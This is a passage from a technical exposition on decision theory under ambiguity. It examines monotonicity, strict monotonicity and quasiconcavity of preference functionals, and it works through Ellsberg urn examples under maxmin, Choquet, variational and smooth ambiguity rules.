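The minimum is at q = −2, where the sum is −20 + 12.5 = −7.5, as before. So the weights are −2 on the state that pays 10 and 3 on the state that pays 0. They add up to one, but the first is negative, so they are not probabilities, and raising the payoff in that state lowers the value.

The repair is to allow only genuine probabilities, with q between 0 and 1. Over that range the sum rises with q, so the minimum is at q = 0, and the new value is 0 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The repaired rule is a variational rule. If p is the reference prior, the cost of another prior q is

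c(q) = ½ [Σ q(s)²/p(s) − 1], summed over all states s

The two rules agree whenever the unrestricted minimum already uses genuine probabilities. The weights at that minimum are

q(s) = p(s) × [1 − (a(s) − E(a))]

The partial derivatives of the mean minus half the variance are all non-negative if and only if no payoff exceeds the mean by more than 1. For equally likely payoffs (0, x), this means that x is at most 2. With a penalty of θ/2 times the variance, the limit is 1/θ, so the mean-variance rule and its repaired version agree on fewer profiles when the investor dislikes variance more. Payoffs far below the mean do not make any derivative negative. A 1 per cent chance of losing 50 has the same variance as the free ticket, which is a 1 per cent chance of winning 50, but its highest payoff exceeds its mean by only 0.5, so both rules give it a value of about −12.9. The repaired rule gives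 the free ticket a value of about 0.005.

Maccheroni and colleagues show that their functional is the best monotone approximation of mean-variance, in the sense that it is the lowest monotone functional that never falls below the mean-variance value. Any such functional must assign at least 0.5 to (0, 2) and therefore, by monotonicity, to (0, 10). One can also read the repaired value as the most that a mean-variance investor could obtain by throwing away part of the payoffs. Given (0, 10), the investor would throw away 8 in the better state.

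After the repair, some gains no longer raise a profile's value. For example, (0, 2), (0, 10) and (0, 1000) all have a value of 0.5. The rule is still usable in applied work. Maccheroni and colleagues derive a monotone version of the capital asset pricing model from it, and *Dynamically Optimal Portfolios for Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* characterises the best investment strategies over time when asset returns are independent.

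### Sure payoffs and lotteries

The argument for monotonicity does not depend on probabilities. If f has a consequence at least as good as that of g in every state, not knowing how likely the states are gives a person no reason to choose g over f. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues make this argument and define a rational preference as a monotone weak order.

The argument is strongest when consequences are sums of money. Trautmann and Wakker (2018), in *Making the Anscombe-Aumann approach to ambiguity suitable for descriptive applications*, regard the axiom as uncontroversial for money. But they consider it debatable when consequences are lotteries, because the person must then judge the lottery in each state without regard to what the act would give in the other states. They describe this requirement as a form of separability rather than monotonicity.

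Cheridito, Delbaen and colleagues (2015) derive the separability explicitly in *Stochastic order-monotone uncertainty-averse preferences*. Suppose two acts differ only on an event A, where the first gives lottery x and the second gives lottery y, and a person strictly prefers the first act. Then x must be better than y in isolation, since otherwise monotonicity would make the second act at least as good as the first. Monotonicity then also implies that x on A is at least as good as y on A, whatever the two acts have in common outside A. This weak version of Savage's sure-thing principle still permits Ellsberg's reversal with three colours, because the bets there do not give a single lottery on the whole event where they differ.

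Monotonicity rules out a pattern of choices like the one Maurice Allais described for known probabilities. Suppose a person chooses whether a red ball from the unknown urn pays $40 or gives an 80 per cent chance of $60. If a black ball pays $40, they may choose $40 for red as well, because the whole act then pays $40 for certain. If a black ball pays nothing, neither option makes the outcome certain, and they may prefer the chance of $60. *An Experimental Test of the Anscombe–Aumann Monotonicity Axiom* reports that people often violate the axiom in a modified Allais problem.

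A defender can reply that the amount paid for black is irrelevant once the ball turns out to be red. The person would then face the same choice between $40 and the chance of $60 in both problems, and would want to undo one of their earlier choices. Trautmann and Wakker answer that several such principles of consistency over time seem self-evident under expected utility, but that people who depart from expected utility cannot satisfy them all. On this view, the wish to revise a choice may be a consequence of caring about certainty and not an error. (Combining monotonicity with recursivity in choices over time also has a strong implication, as *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* shows: adding a sure amount to every payoff must raise the value by exactly that amount.)

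### A coin and an urn

The Allais pattern depends on a taste for certainty. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, give an example that depends only on ambiguity. Someone tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from an urn with an unknown mixture of red and black. The coin bet pays $10 for heads and nothing for tails, whatever the colour. The second bet depends on both:

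| | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | $10 | $1 |
| Tails | $0 | $9 |

Suppose the person is risk-neutral, so we can measure utility in dollars. If the ball is red, the two bets are identical. If it is black, the second bet gives an even chance of $1 or $9, which is worth $5, the same as the first bet's even chance of $10 or nothing. The bets are therefore equally good whichever colour is drawn, and monotonicity requires the person to be indifferent between them.

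Yet someone who dislikes ambiguity has a reason to prefer the coin bet, which leaves nothing uncertain once the coin lands. The second bet still leaves them with an ambiguous bet, on red after heads or on black after tails.

The order of the calculation makes a large difference. With a Choquet weight of 0.4 on each colour, Schmeidler's version first averages over the coin within each colour, which gives $5 for each, so the second bet is worth $5. Monet and Vergopoulos apply the Choquet rule to the colours first, once for each side of the coin. The bet is worth 1 + 9 × 0.4 = $4.60 after heads and 9 × 0.4 = $3.60 after tails, for an average of $4.10. The coin bet is worth $5 in both versions.

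The defenders' best reply is that in the Anscombe–Aumann setting the ball is drawn before the coin is tossed. By the time of the toss, the person knows the colour and faces a bet with known odds, worth $5, so no ambiguity remains to dislike. Monet and Vergopoulos accept that judging the bets colour by colour makes sense if events happen in that order. They object that many problems do not specify an order, and that a person may reasonably think of the coin as landing first.

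Requiring monotonicity in both orders, to avoid choosing between them, would rule out aversion to ambiguity. Consider a bet that pays $10 for heads with red or tails with black, and a person who treats the colours alike. Judged colour by colour, the bet always gives an even chance of $10, so it is as good as the coin bet. Judged by the side of the coin, it becomes a bet on red after heads and a bet on black after tails. These are equally good to this person, so the original bet is as good as a bet on red. The coin bet and the bet on red must then be equally good, which contradicts the choices of Ellsberg's majority.

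Anyone who makes those choices therefore violates one of the two requirements, and dominance alone cannot settle which, because both are dominance arguments. Monotonicity remains safe for sure payoffs: if one bet pays at least as much money as another for every combination of colour and coin, the order in which colour and coin are resolved does not matter. For lotteries, monotonicity is partly an assumption about how the person pictures the sequence of events.

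### Models that weaken or drop the axiom

Bommier (2017), in *A dual approach to ambiguity aversion*, keeps monotonicity for sure payoffs and weakens it for the rest. The new axiom ranks f at least as high as g if, in every state, the lottery from f first-order stochastically dominates the lottery from g, meaning that f offers at least as high a chance of reaching every payoff level. When both acts pay a sure sum of money in each state, the condition is that f pays at least as much as g in every state.

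The new axiom does not apply to the coin and urn example because, if the ball is black, the second bet offers a higher chance than the coin bet of winning at least $1 but a lower chance of winning $10. The person can therefore prefer the coin bet without violating the axiom.

Bommier's approach first combines the lotteries for the different states into one equivalent lottery with known odds, and then values that lottery using the person's attitude to risk. With a weight of 0.4 on each colour, the calculation for the second bet goes as follows:

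- The chance of at least $1 is 50 per cent if the ball is red and 100 per cent if it is black. The Choquet rule combines these into 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.
- The chance of at least $9 is 50 per cent for either colour, so it remains 0.5.
- The chance of $10 is 50 per cent for red and zero for black, which gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

So the first dollar has a weight of 0.7, each of the next eight has 0.5, and the tenth has 0.2, for a total of $0.70 + $4.00 + $0.20 = $4.90. The person prefers the coin bet, but by much less than if they imagine the coin landing first.

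Cheridito and colleagues use the same weaker axiom and add a preference for mixtures. Their model can accommodate both Ellsberg's and Allais's choices, and it allows a person to rank the same two lotteries differently in different states. Giving up expected utility over lotteries would not be enough to allow such rankings. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (Laeven and Stadje, 2023) replaces expected utility with a rule that distorts known probabilities, but its formula still values each state's lottery separately before combining the results.

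A more radical option is to drop monotonicity even for sure payoffs, as one version of Simon Grant and Ben Polak's model does. Grant and Polak, in *Mean-Dispersion Preferences and Constant Absolute Uncertainty Aversion*, study formulas of the form

V(a) = μ − ρ(d)

where μ is the mean utility under a given probability, d lists how far each state's utility is from the mean, and ρ is a penalty for dispersion. Mean-variance fits this form, but so do some monotone rules. With two equally likely states, let ρ be c times the average distance from the mean. For the bet on red, that distance is 50. If c = 0.2, the value is 50 − 10 = 40, and the formula is the same as maxmin with priors from 0.4 to 0.6. If c = 1.2, the value is 50 − 60 = −10, below the worst payoff. Here monotonicity amounts to a limit on the penalty: c can be at most 1. Without that limit, the model has to allow for someone who refuses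 a free bet that cannot lose, and the dispute about lotteries offers no defence of that choice.

Trautmann and Wakker suggest a way to keep the functional I without assuming that people obey the axiom for lotteries. For each lottery, they separately measure the sum of money that the person finds equally good, and then they ask only about acts that pay money. From these answers they derive the preferences of an idealised "twin", who shares the person's attitude to ambiguity and satisfies the Anscombe–Aumann assumptions by construction. The real person may rank the coin bet above the second bet, while the twin is indifferent. This method can still test any property of ambiguity attitude that can be defined in the full setting, even if real people do not judge each state's lottery in isolation.

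## Checking strict monotonicity

Under a monotone rule, raising a payoff never lowers the value of a profile, but the value may stay the same. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed judging each option by its worst outcome, which gives the rule

I(a) = min a(s), over all states s

This rule is normalised, monotone, continuous and quasiconcave, but it is not strictly monotone, because it gives (0, 0) and (0, 10) the same value, 0. Someone who follows it sees no advantage in a free ticket that pays 10 in one of two states.

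### Three strengths

Suppose that a is at least as high as b in every state. One can require I(a) > I(b) under any of three conditions:

- a is higher than b in at least one state. This is strict monotonicity.
- a is higher than b in every state.
- a is higher than b by the same amount k > 0 in every state.

Strict monotonicity is the strongest requirement because it applies to the smallest improvements. The weakest requires I to increase when every payoff rises by the same amount k > 0. If I is also monotone, this weakest requirement implies that I(a) > I(b) whenever a pays at least k more than b in every state, because I(a) ≥ I(b + k) > I(b).

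With finitely many states, a gain in every state is a gain of at least a fixed amount, the smallest of the gains. Strictness for gains in every state is therefore equivalent to strictness for uniform gains, and Wald's rule satisfies both. With infinitely many states, the two conditions can differ. If a pointer stops strictly between 0 and 1, a profile that pays the pointer's position pays more than a sure 0 in every state. But Wald's rule, which here takes the greatest lower bound of the payoffs, still values the profile at 0.

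### Tests for maxmin and Choquet rules

With finitely many states, a maxmin rule is strictly monotone exactly when every prior in its closed set C gives every state a positive probability.

To see that this is sufficient, let a be at least as high as b everywhere and higher in state s. Because C is closed, some prior p in C attains the minimum for a. Since p(s) is positive,

I(a) = Eₚ[a] > Eₚ[b] ≥ I(b)

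Strict monotonicity requires every prior in C to give every state positive probability. If some prior in C gives state s zero probability, then a profile that pays 10 in s and 0 elsewhere has a lowest expected value of 0, the same as a sure 0.

The set of priors from 0.4 to 0.6 for Ellsberg's unknown urn passes this test. Wald's rule fails because it is maxmin with every possible prior in C. The rule for the three-colour urn that admits every prior giving red one third also fails, because one of those priors gives black a probability of zero. This is why the bet on black was worth 0. C must be closed because otherwise every prior in it could give black a positive probability, but with those probabilities coming arbitrarily close to zero, the bet on black would still be worth 0.

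The bet on black can only help, but the rule does not rank it above nothing, because the urn may contain no black balls. Breaking such ties by expected value would lead back to lexicographic preferences, which have no certainty equivalents. Ellsberg's weighted average is a better remedy. If the person gives a weight of 1 per cent to a best estimate of one third for each colour, the bet on black is worth about 0.3, and the rule is strictly monotone. Because the weight can be arbitrarily small, choices measured with any error could hardly show that a person violates strict monotonicity rather than merely coming close.

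Strict monotonicity is easier to satisfy under the smooth rule. If φ is strictly increasing, it is enough that each state has positive probability under at least one prior with positive weight μ(p). Raising the payoff in any state then raises at least one term in the average and lowers none.

For a Choquet rule, the test is whether adding a state to an event always raises the event's weight. Number the states from the highest payoff to the lowest. Collecting the terms of the formula by state gives

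I(a) = the sum, for i from 1 to n, of a(sᵢ) × [v({s₁, …, sᵢ}) − v({s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁})]

where the weight of the empty event is 0. Each bracket is the weight that a state adds to the states with higher payoffs. If all such additions are positive, a small increase in one payoff that leaves the order unchanged must raise the value. (If several payoffs are equal, number the one that rises first among them.) A larger increase is a series of these steps, with a new numbering whenever the order changes.

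Conversely, suppose that adding the state s to an event A leaves the event's weight unchanged. Then a bet on A is worth as much as a bet on "A or s", although the second bet also wins in s.

Suppose each colour in the unknown urn has a weight of 0.4. Adding red to the empty event raises the weight from 0 to 0.4, and adding black then raises it to 1, so this rule is strictly monotone. Now suppose there are three states, and every event has a weight of 0.4 except the empty event, which has 0, and the certain event, which has 1. This rule is not strictly monotone, because the profiles (100, 0, 0) and (100, 100, 0) are both worth 40. It is the α-maxmin rule with α = 0.6 and every possible prior in C, so it depends only on the highest and lowest payoffs.

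### Null events

When there are uncountably many states, even expected utility is not strictly monotone. For any prior, fewer than n states can have probability above 1/n, because otherwise the total would exceed one. Applying this to n = 2, 3, 4 and so on shows that at most countably many states have positive probability. So some state has probability zero, and raising the payoff in that state alone leaves expected utility unchanged. For example, if the pointer is equally likely to stop anywhere, paying 10 more when it stops at exactly 0.5 adds nothing to expected utility.

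The usual fix is to ignore null events, which have probability zero. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (Shapiro and Ugurlu, 2018) requires a strict improvement only if one profile is at least as high as another outside a null event, and higher on an event with positive probability. Expected utility satisfies this version when the prior is countably additive, meaning that the probabilities of a sequence of disjoint events sum to the probability of their union.

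Decision theorists often require this only for finitely many events, and then the repair can fail. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, consider a finitely additive probability on states 1, 2, 3, … that gives every state probability zero. Suppose a profile pays 1/i in state i. For any n, it pays at most 1/n except in finitely many states, which together have probability zero. Its expected value is therefore 0, although it pays more than 0 in every state. Strictness for uniform gains still holds, since adding k to every payoff adds k to the expected value. Schervish and colleagues explain that de Finetti excluded an option only if another beats it by at least a fixed positive amount in every state, so that his theory would permit such probabilities.

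For maxmin rules, Shapiro and Ugurlu start from a reference probability that determines which events are null. They prove that the rule is strictly monotone, apart from null events, exactly when every prior that attains the minimum for some profile has a positive density almost everywhere. Average value at risk, a common financial risk measure, fails this condition. Applied to payoffs, it averages the worst ones that make up a given share of the probability. If four equally likely states pay 0, 10, 20 and 30 and the share is one half, the value is 5. It remains 5 if the 30 becomes 300, because the minimising prior assigns zero probability to the two best states.

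With a capacity, an event of weight zero can still affect a profile's value. *The Dunford-Choquet integral* (2026) calls a capacity null-additive if adding an event of weight zero to another event never changes the other event's weight. The capacity that matches the maxmin rule for the three-colour urn is not null-additive, because black and yellow each have weight 0 but "black or yellow" has weight two thirds. Ignoring black would equate a bet on yellow, worth 0, with a bet on "black or yellow", worth 66.7. It is safer to call an event null only if changing the payoffs on it never changes the value of any profile. By that definition black is not null, so the rule violates strict monotonicity by valuing the bet on black at 0.

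### A thick region of indifference

Wald's rule at least has strictness for uniform gains. A rule can lack even that and still be normalised, monotone, continuous and quasiconcave. On two states, with K running from −20 to 20, let

I(x, y) = max(min(x, y), 0) + min((x + y)/2, 0)

At most one of the two terms is nonzero. If both payoffs are positive, the value is the lower payoff. If the average payoff is negative, the value is the average. Otherwise, the value is 0.

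The four properties are easy to verify:

- Normalised: a sure k is worth k + 0 if k is positive, 0 + k if k is negative, and 0 if k is 0.
- Monotone and continuous: the minimum, the average and the comparisons with 0 are all monotone and continuous, and so is the sum of the two terms.
- Quasiconcave: the profiles worth at least t must form a set that contains all mixtures of its members. For t above 0, they are the profiles with both payoffs at least t. For t at or below 0, they are the profiles with an average of at least t. Mixing two profiles preserves either condition.

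In each state, (−4, 11) pays 1 more than (−5, 10). Both have a negative lowest payoff and a positive average, so both are worth 0.

If we plot x against y, the profiles worth 0 fill two triangles. One has corners at (0, 0), (20, 0) and (20, −20), and the other is its mirror image. Together they cover a quarter of the square of possible profiles. The profile (−5, 10) lies inside the second triangle, so any small enough change to its payoffs leaves its value at 0. Under most rules in this literature, the profiles with a given value form a curve instead. If we add k to both payoffs of (−5, 10), the value is 2.5 + k for k below −2.5, 0 for k between −2.5 and 5, and k − 5 for k above 5.

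Translation invariance rules this out, because I(a + k) = I(a) + k, which exceeds I(a) for any positive k. Positive homogeneity does not rule it out, because the rule in the example already multiplies the value by any positive factor applied to both payoffs. Translation invariance still does not imply strict monotonicity, since Wald's rule is translation invariant but not strictly monotone.

Concavity would be enough. A functional is concave if a mixture is worth at least the weighted average of the two values, which is more than quasiconcavity requires. Let M be the highest payoff in a + k, and mix a small share ε of a sure M into a. If ε is small enough, this raises no payoff by more than k, so by monotonicity a + k is worth at least as much as the mixture. By concavity and normalisation, the mixture is worth at least (1 − ε)I(a) + εM, which exceeds I(a) because M is higher than every payoff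 in a. The example is not concave, because an equal mixture of (−5, 10) and a sure 20 is (7.5, 15), which is worth 7.5, while the average of their values, 0 and 20, is 10.

### What strictness guarantees

Strict monotonicity ensures that a person who picks an option with the highest value never picks a dominated one. Under a rule that is only monotone, a dominated option can tie for best. In an example from Shapiro and Ugurlu, a planner chooses a quantity between 1 and 2 in each of four scenarios and wants to minimise the highest possible cost. A unit costs 1 in two of the scenarios and 4 in the other two. Choosing 1 everywhere gives a highest cost of 4. Choosing 2 in the scenarios where a unit costs 1 leaves the highest cost at 4, so the rule counts this plan as optimal too. But if one of those scenarios occurs, the planner pays 2 instead of 1.

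Pichler, Liu and Shapiro (2018), in *Risk averse stochastic programming*, show that under any monotone rule, choosing the best option in each state produces an overall optimum, given some technical conditions. Strict monotonicity adds the converse, that every overall optimum is best in each state, apart from null events. If a plan fell short in a non-null event, improving it there would give a strictly higher value. A planner whose rule is only monotone can therefore still avoid waste by optimising state by state. A unique optimal plan also remains optimal at later stages without strictness, as long as the planner's earlier and later rankings are consistent.

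Strict monotonicity also means that every state matters, whatever the payoffs in the other states. This is stronger than requiring that no state is null. Under Wald's rule neither state is null, since raising (0, 10) to (1, 10) raises the value. But as long as the first state pays 0, raising the second state's payoff above 10 doesn't change the value.

Strictness also matters for measurement, because an interviewer often looks for a payoff or price at which the person is indifferent. Suppose the interviewer asks what price, in utility units, would make buying (−5, 10) as good as a sure 0. Under the rule with the thick region, every price from −5 to 2.5 is a correct answer, so the person would be equally content to pay 2.5 for the bet, get it free, or receive 5 for taking it. If the rule is strict for uniform gains, at most one price is correct. If the interviewer instead varies the payoff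 in a single state, only strict monotonicity guarantees at most one answer. Under Wald's rule, for example, (0, y) is as good as a sure 0 for every y ≥ 0.

*Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* assumes strict monotonicity before deriving a unique canonical certainty equivalent for each act, but normalisation is enough for that uniqueness. Strict monotonicity does not make the best choice unique. For example, an expected utility maximiser who gives two states equal probability is indifferent among (100, 0), (50, 50) and (0, 100).

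### A weaker condition at the boundary

Some theories need only part of what strict monotonicity provides. In *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity*, Ozbek (2026) lets K run from 0 to 1 and assumes that every profile paying 0 or 1 in at least one state, except a sure 0 or a sure 1, is as good as some sure payoff strictly between 0 and 1. Ozbek calls this boundary interiority and uses it because the model's event weights depend on the certainty equivalent and are defined only between the endpoints.

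Strict monotonicity implies boundary interiority, since such a profile is better than a sure 0 and worse than a sure 1. For expected utility with finitely many states, the two conditions are equivalent because both require every state to have positive probability. For a Choquet rule, boundary interiority requires every event other than the empty and the certain one to have a weight strictly between 0 and 1. The three-state capacity that gives all these events a weight of 0.4 meets this condition but is not strictly monotone.

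Neither boundary interiority nor strictness for uniform gains implies the other. Wald's rule is strict for uniform gains but values the profile (0, 1) at 0, which violates Ozbek's boundary interiority condition. The rule with the thick region is not strict for uniform gains, but it satisfies the corresponding condition on its own payoff range. Except for the sure payoffs of −20 and 20, every profile that pays −20 or 20 in some state is worth strictly between −20 and 20.

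## Checking quasiconcavity, the preference for hedging

Quasiconcavity concerns how a combination of bets compares with each bet alone. Monotonicity does not determine this for the bets on red and on black from the unknown urn, nor does it rank those two bets against each other.

### Schmeidler's axiom

Schmeidler introduced the corresponding condition on preferences and called it uncertainty aversion. As Karni and colleagues state it, for any acts f and g and any weight α strictly between 0 and 1,

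if f ∼ g, then αf + (1 − α)g ≿ f

Under quasiconcavity, a person who finds two acts equally good must find every mixture of them at least as good as either act. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call this condition convexity.

Under the maxmin rule with priors from 0.4 to 0.6, the bets on red and on black are worth 40 each, but their even mixture pays 50 for certain. Uneven mixtures help less. With a weight of three quarters on the bet on red, the mixture pays 75 on red and 25 on black, and its value under the worst prior is 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 25 = 45.

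The axiom applies only to acts that are equally good, while quasiconcavity applies to any two profiles a and b:

I(αa + (1 − α)b) ≥ the smaller of I(a) and I(b)

If I is continuous, the two conditions are equivalent. Quasiconcavity implies the axiom, because when I(a) = I(b) the smaller value is their common value. For the converse, suppose that the axiom holds but some mixture c of a and b is worth less than both. We can label a and b so that I(a) ≥ I(b) > I(c). The value changes continuously from I(a) to I(c) along the straight line from a to c, so it equals I(b) at some profile d on that line. Since c lies between d and b, it is a mixture of two equally good profiles. The axiom then implies I(c) ≥ I(b), which contradicts I(b) > I(c).

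The proof needs continuity. Suppose a person ranks profiles by their highest payoff and breaks ties by the lowest payoff, then by the payoff for red. This ranking is complete, transitive and monotone. Two different profiles never tie, so the axiom holds trivially. But the person ranks the mixture (50, 50) below both (100, 0) and (0, 100). The ranking violates Archimedean continuity, so no functional I represents it.

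### Why a taste for mixtures suggests ambiguity aversion

A mixture averages utilities, not sums of money, so risk aversion cannot explain a strict preference for it. An expected utility maximiser who is indifferent between two acts is also indifferent between either act and any mixture of the two, whatever their prior and however much they dislike risk. If someone is indifferent between the bets on red and on black but strictly prefers the even mixture, no single prior can account for their choices. The only difference that could matter here is that the mixture's chance of winning does not depend on what is in the urn, so it is natural to conclude that the person dislikes depending on something they know so little about.

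The axiom also fits the choices of Ellsberg's majority. Someone who treats the colours alike finds bets on either colour in the unknown urn equally good, and an even mixture of those bets is the same as a bet on the known urn. Under the axiom, such a person cannot prefer the unknown urn, and the majority's preference for the known urn is a strict preference for a mixture. Similarly, for the three-colour urn, under the rule that admits every prior giving red one third, bets on black and on yellow are worth 0 each, but their even mixture is worth 33.3. Expected utility also satisfies the axiom, but it implies indifference between the mixture and two equally good bets, so the axiom rules out disliking hedging but does not require liking it.

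This connection with Ellsberg's choices depends on expected utility over lotteries. Dean and Ortoleva, in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, drop that assumption and mix outcomes instead of probabilities. Their even mixture of $100 and nothing is the sum whose utility is halfway between theirs. They show that someone who likes all hedges of this kind may still prefer the unknown urn.

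Suppose the person's worst prior gives red a probability of 0.4, but they treat a known even chance as if it were 0.35. Hedging the bets on red and black gives them a sure 50, which is better than the 40 that a bet on red is worth to them. But a bet on the known urn is worth only 35 to them, so they would rather bet on the unknown one. Dean and Ortoleva exclude this case with a further axiom that ensures the person distorts known odds less severely than unknown ones. In the Anscombe–Aumann setting, risk independence already excludes it.

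Even in that setting, the axiom requires much more than Ellsberg's choices support, because it applies to every pair of equally good acts, not only to pairs whose mixture removes all the ambiguity. Epstein (1999) also finds the axiom less appealing where acts do not involve lotteries. A rival definition of ambiguity aversion instead compares the person with an expected utility maximiser.

### Tests for the usual rules

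Every maxmin rule passes. Let p be a worst prior for the mixture of a and b. Then

I(αa + (1 − α)b) = αEₚ[a] + (1 − α)Eₚ[b] ≥ αI(a) + (1 − α)I(b)

because the expected value of a profile under p cannot be below its lowest expected value. The right-hand side is an average of I(a) and I(b), so it is at least the smaller of the two. The mixture can be better than this average because a and b may have different worst priors, and no single prior is then worst for both. The variational rule passes by the same argument, since one can divide the cost c(p) between the two profiles in the proportions α and 1 − α.

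The smooth rule is quasiconcave when φ is concave. The expected value under each prior is linear in the payoffs, so φ of that expected value is concave, and so is the weighted average over priors. Applying φ⁻¹ does not change the ranking, so the certainty equivalent is quasiconcave. With the square root, the bets on red and black are worth about 49.5 each, less than their mixture. With squares, they are worth about 51.0 each, more than their mixture, so quasiconcavity fails. A concave φ is not always necessary, because if the person gives all the weight to one prior, any increasing φ gives expected utility.

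The α-maxmin rule can satisfy quasiconcavity with two states and violate it with three. For the unknown urn, with α = 0.75 and priors from 0.4 to 0.6, the rule gives the same values as maxmin with priors from 0.45 to 0.55, so it is quasiconcave. With three states, every prior possible and α = 0.99, the value of a profile is 0.99 times its lowest payoff plus 0.01 times its highest. The profiles (100, 0, 0) and (0, 100, 0) are then worth 1 each, but their even mixture, (50, 50, 0), is worth only 0.5. Mixing halves the highest payoff without raising the lowest, so it can leave even someone who gives almost all the weight to the worst case worse off.

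A Choquet rule passes exactly when its capacity is convex (another name is supermodular). If the capacity is convex, the rule is a maxmin rule and therefore passes. If it is not convex, there are events A and B with

v(A or B) + v(A and B) < v(A) + v(B)

Let A be the event with the greater weight, or either one if the weights are equal. Compare a bet of 100 on A with a bet of 100 on B plus a sure k = 100 × [v(A) − v(B)]. Both are worth 100v(A). Their even mixture pays k/2 for certain, another 50 if at least one of the events occurs, and another 50 if both do. Its value is

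k/2 + 50 × [v(A or B) + v(A and B)] < k/2 + 50 × [v(A) + v(B)] = 100v(A)

so the mixture is worse than either component. (If 100 + k is outside the payoff range, smaller stakes give the same result.)

With two colours, the capacity is convex whenever the colours' weights add up to no more than 1. Someone who follows the Choquet rule and values both bets on the unknown urn below 50 therefore passes the quasiconcavity test. A person who follows this rule and dislikes ambiguous bets can fail only when there are at least three states.

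### An urn with 120 balls

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe such a person. An urn holds 120 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 90 are blue, green or yellow in unknown proportions. The person follows the Choquet rule with these weights:

| Event | Weight | Probability if all four colours are equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| One of the unknown colours | 7/32 | 1/4 |
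| Two of the unknown colours | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| All three unknown colours | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Adding red to an event always adds 1/4 to its weight.

A bet of 100 on green is worth 100 × 7/32, or about 21.9, and so is a bet on blue. Their even mixture pays 50 if the ball is green or blue, which is worth 50 × 3/8 = 18.75. The person therefore prefers either bet to the mixture, which violates Schmeidler's axiom. The capacity is not convex, because the combined weight of green and blue, 12/32, is less than the sum of their separate weights, 14/32.

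Yet the person appears to dislike ambiguity. They value a bet on red at 25, which is more than they value a bet on green, and they never give an event more weight than it would have if the four colours were equally common. The rival definition therefore counts them as ambiguity averse.

The person dislikes the mixture, which is only a partial hedge, because it replaces a bet on one ambiguous event with a bet on another that they discount more heavily. The weight of "green or blue" is 1/8 below its probability in the right-hand column, while the weight of green alone is only 1/32 below. Halving the stake does not make up for a discount four times as large. Mixing all three bets equally gives a complete hedge, which the person prefers to a single bet. It pays 33.3 unless the ball is red, and it is worth 25 because the person does not discount the event that the ball has one of the unknown colours.

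No maxmin rule can reproduce these weights. If green and blue each have a probability of at least 7/32 under every prior, then "green or blue" has a probability of at least 14/32, which is more than its weight of 12/32. Someone who thinks of ambiguity as uncertainty about the true probabilities could therefore object that this weight is too low. A defender of the Choquet rule need not accept this objection, because in that theory the weights express how willing the person is to bet on an event and don't have to be the lowest of a set of probabilities.

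### Which pairs of acts allow a gain

Rules that satisfy the axiom can still disagree about when a mixture is strictly better. Peter Klibanoff's *Characterizing Uncertainty Aversion Through Preference for Mixtures* compares Choquet expected utility with maxmin on this point, characterising each theory by the pairs of acts for which it allows a strict preference for a mixture.

A person thinks an urn with 100 balls holds either 30 red, 40 black and 30 yellow, or 40 red, 20 black and 40 yellow. They follow maxmin with these two priors and all their averages. A bet of 100 on red has expected values of 30 and 40, so it is worth 30. A bet of 50 on "red or black" has expected values of 35 and 30, so it is also worth 30. Their even mixture has the profile (75, 25, 0) and expected values of 32.5 and 35, so it is worth 32.5.

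If these two bets are equally good, no Choquet rule allows a strict gain from mixing them. Neither bet pays more for black than for red, or more for yellow than for black, so the order red, black, yellow runs from best to worst, with ties, for both. The rule therefore applies the same weights to both bets, and the value of the mixture is the average of their values. Under a Choquet rule, mixing helps only if one act pays more in some state than in another and the second act does the reverse. Under maxmin, mixing can also help if the acts do badly under different priors. Here the bet on red does worse if the urn holds 30 red balls, and the bet on "red or black" does worse if it holds 40.

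Under maxmin, hedging between two profiles yields a gain for some set of priors unless one profile is sure or one equals a positive multiple of the other plus a sure amount. In those cases, the same prior is worst for both profiles.

### Quasiconcave and concave functionals

The proof for maxmin established concavity, meaning that a mixture of two profiles is worth at least the weighted average of their values. Schmeidler's axiom does not require concavity, because it depends only on how the person ranks profiles.

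For example, suppose V is the cube of the maxmin value. It represents the same preference and is also quasiconcave. V values the bet on red at 40³ = 64,000 and a sure 0 at 0. Their even mixture, (50, 0), has a value of only 20³ = 8,000, which is below the average of 32,000, so V is not concave. When a formula gives values in arbitrary units, we therefore can't infer anything about the person's taste for mixtures from the formula's failure to be concave.

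In terms of choices, concavity of the normalised functional I requires a mixture of two acts to be at least as good as the same mixture of their certainty equivalents. A person can satisfy Schmeidler's axiom without meeting this requirement.

Under the smooth rule, I can fail to be concave even when φ is concave. Suppose the priors 0.4 and 0.6 have equal weight, and φ has a slope of 1 up to 60 and a slope of one half above it. The profile (100, 50) has expected values of 70 and 80 and is worth 75. Mixing it with a sure 0, with a weight of 0.8 on (100, 50), gives (80, 40), which has expected values of 56 and 64 and is worth 59. If I were concave, (80, 40) would be worth at least 60, which is the same mixture of the certainty equivalents 75 and 0.

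Mixing with a sure payoff provides no hedge, but it matters here because this person dislikes ambiguity only when the expected values lie on both sides of 60. *Uncertainty averse preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2011) studies complete, transitive and monotone preferences that satisfy Schmeidler's axiom, and therefore allows for attitudes like this one.

Translation invariance removes the difference between quasiconcavity and concavity. Suppose that I(a) is at least I(b), and add the sure amount k = I(a) − I(b) to every payoff of b, assuming that the payoff range has room for it. Then b + k is worth as much as a, so by quasiconcavity their mixture is worth at least I(a). That mixture is αa + (1 − α)b with (1 − α)k added to every payoff, so

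I(αa + (1 − α)b) ≥ I(a) − (1 − α)k = αI(a) + (1 − α)I(b)

For Choquet and variational rules, as for maxmin, either property is therefore enough to establish the other.

### Raiffa's coin

In 1961 Howard Raiffa used coin tosses to argue against the common choices in Ellsberg's three-colour example, red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". He reasoned that people who choose this way should prefer a fair coin toss between the two bets they chose to one between the two they rejected. But whatever colour is drawn, exactly one of the chosen bets and one of the rejected bets wins, so both tosses give an even chance of the prize.

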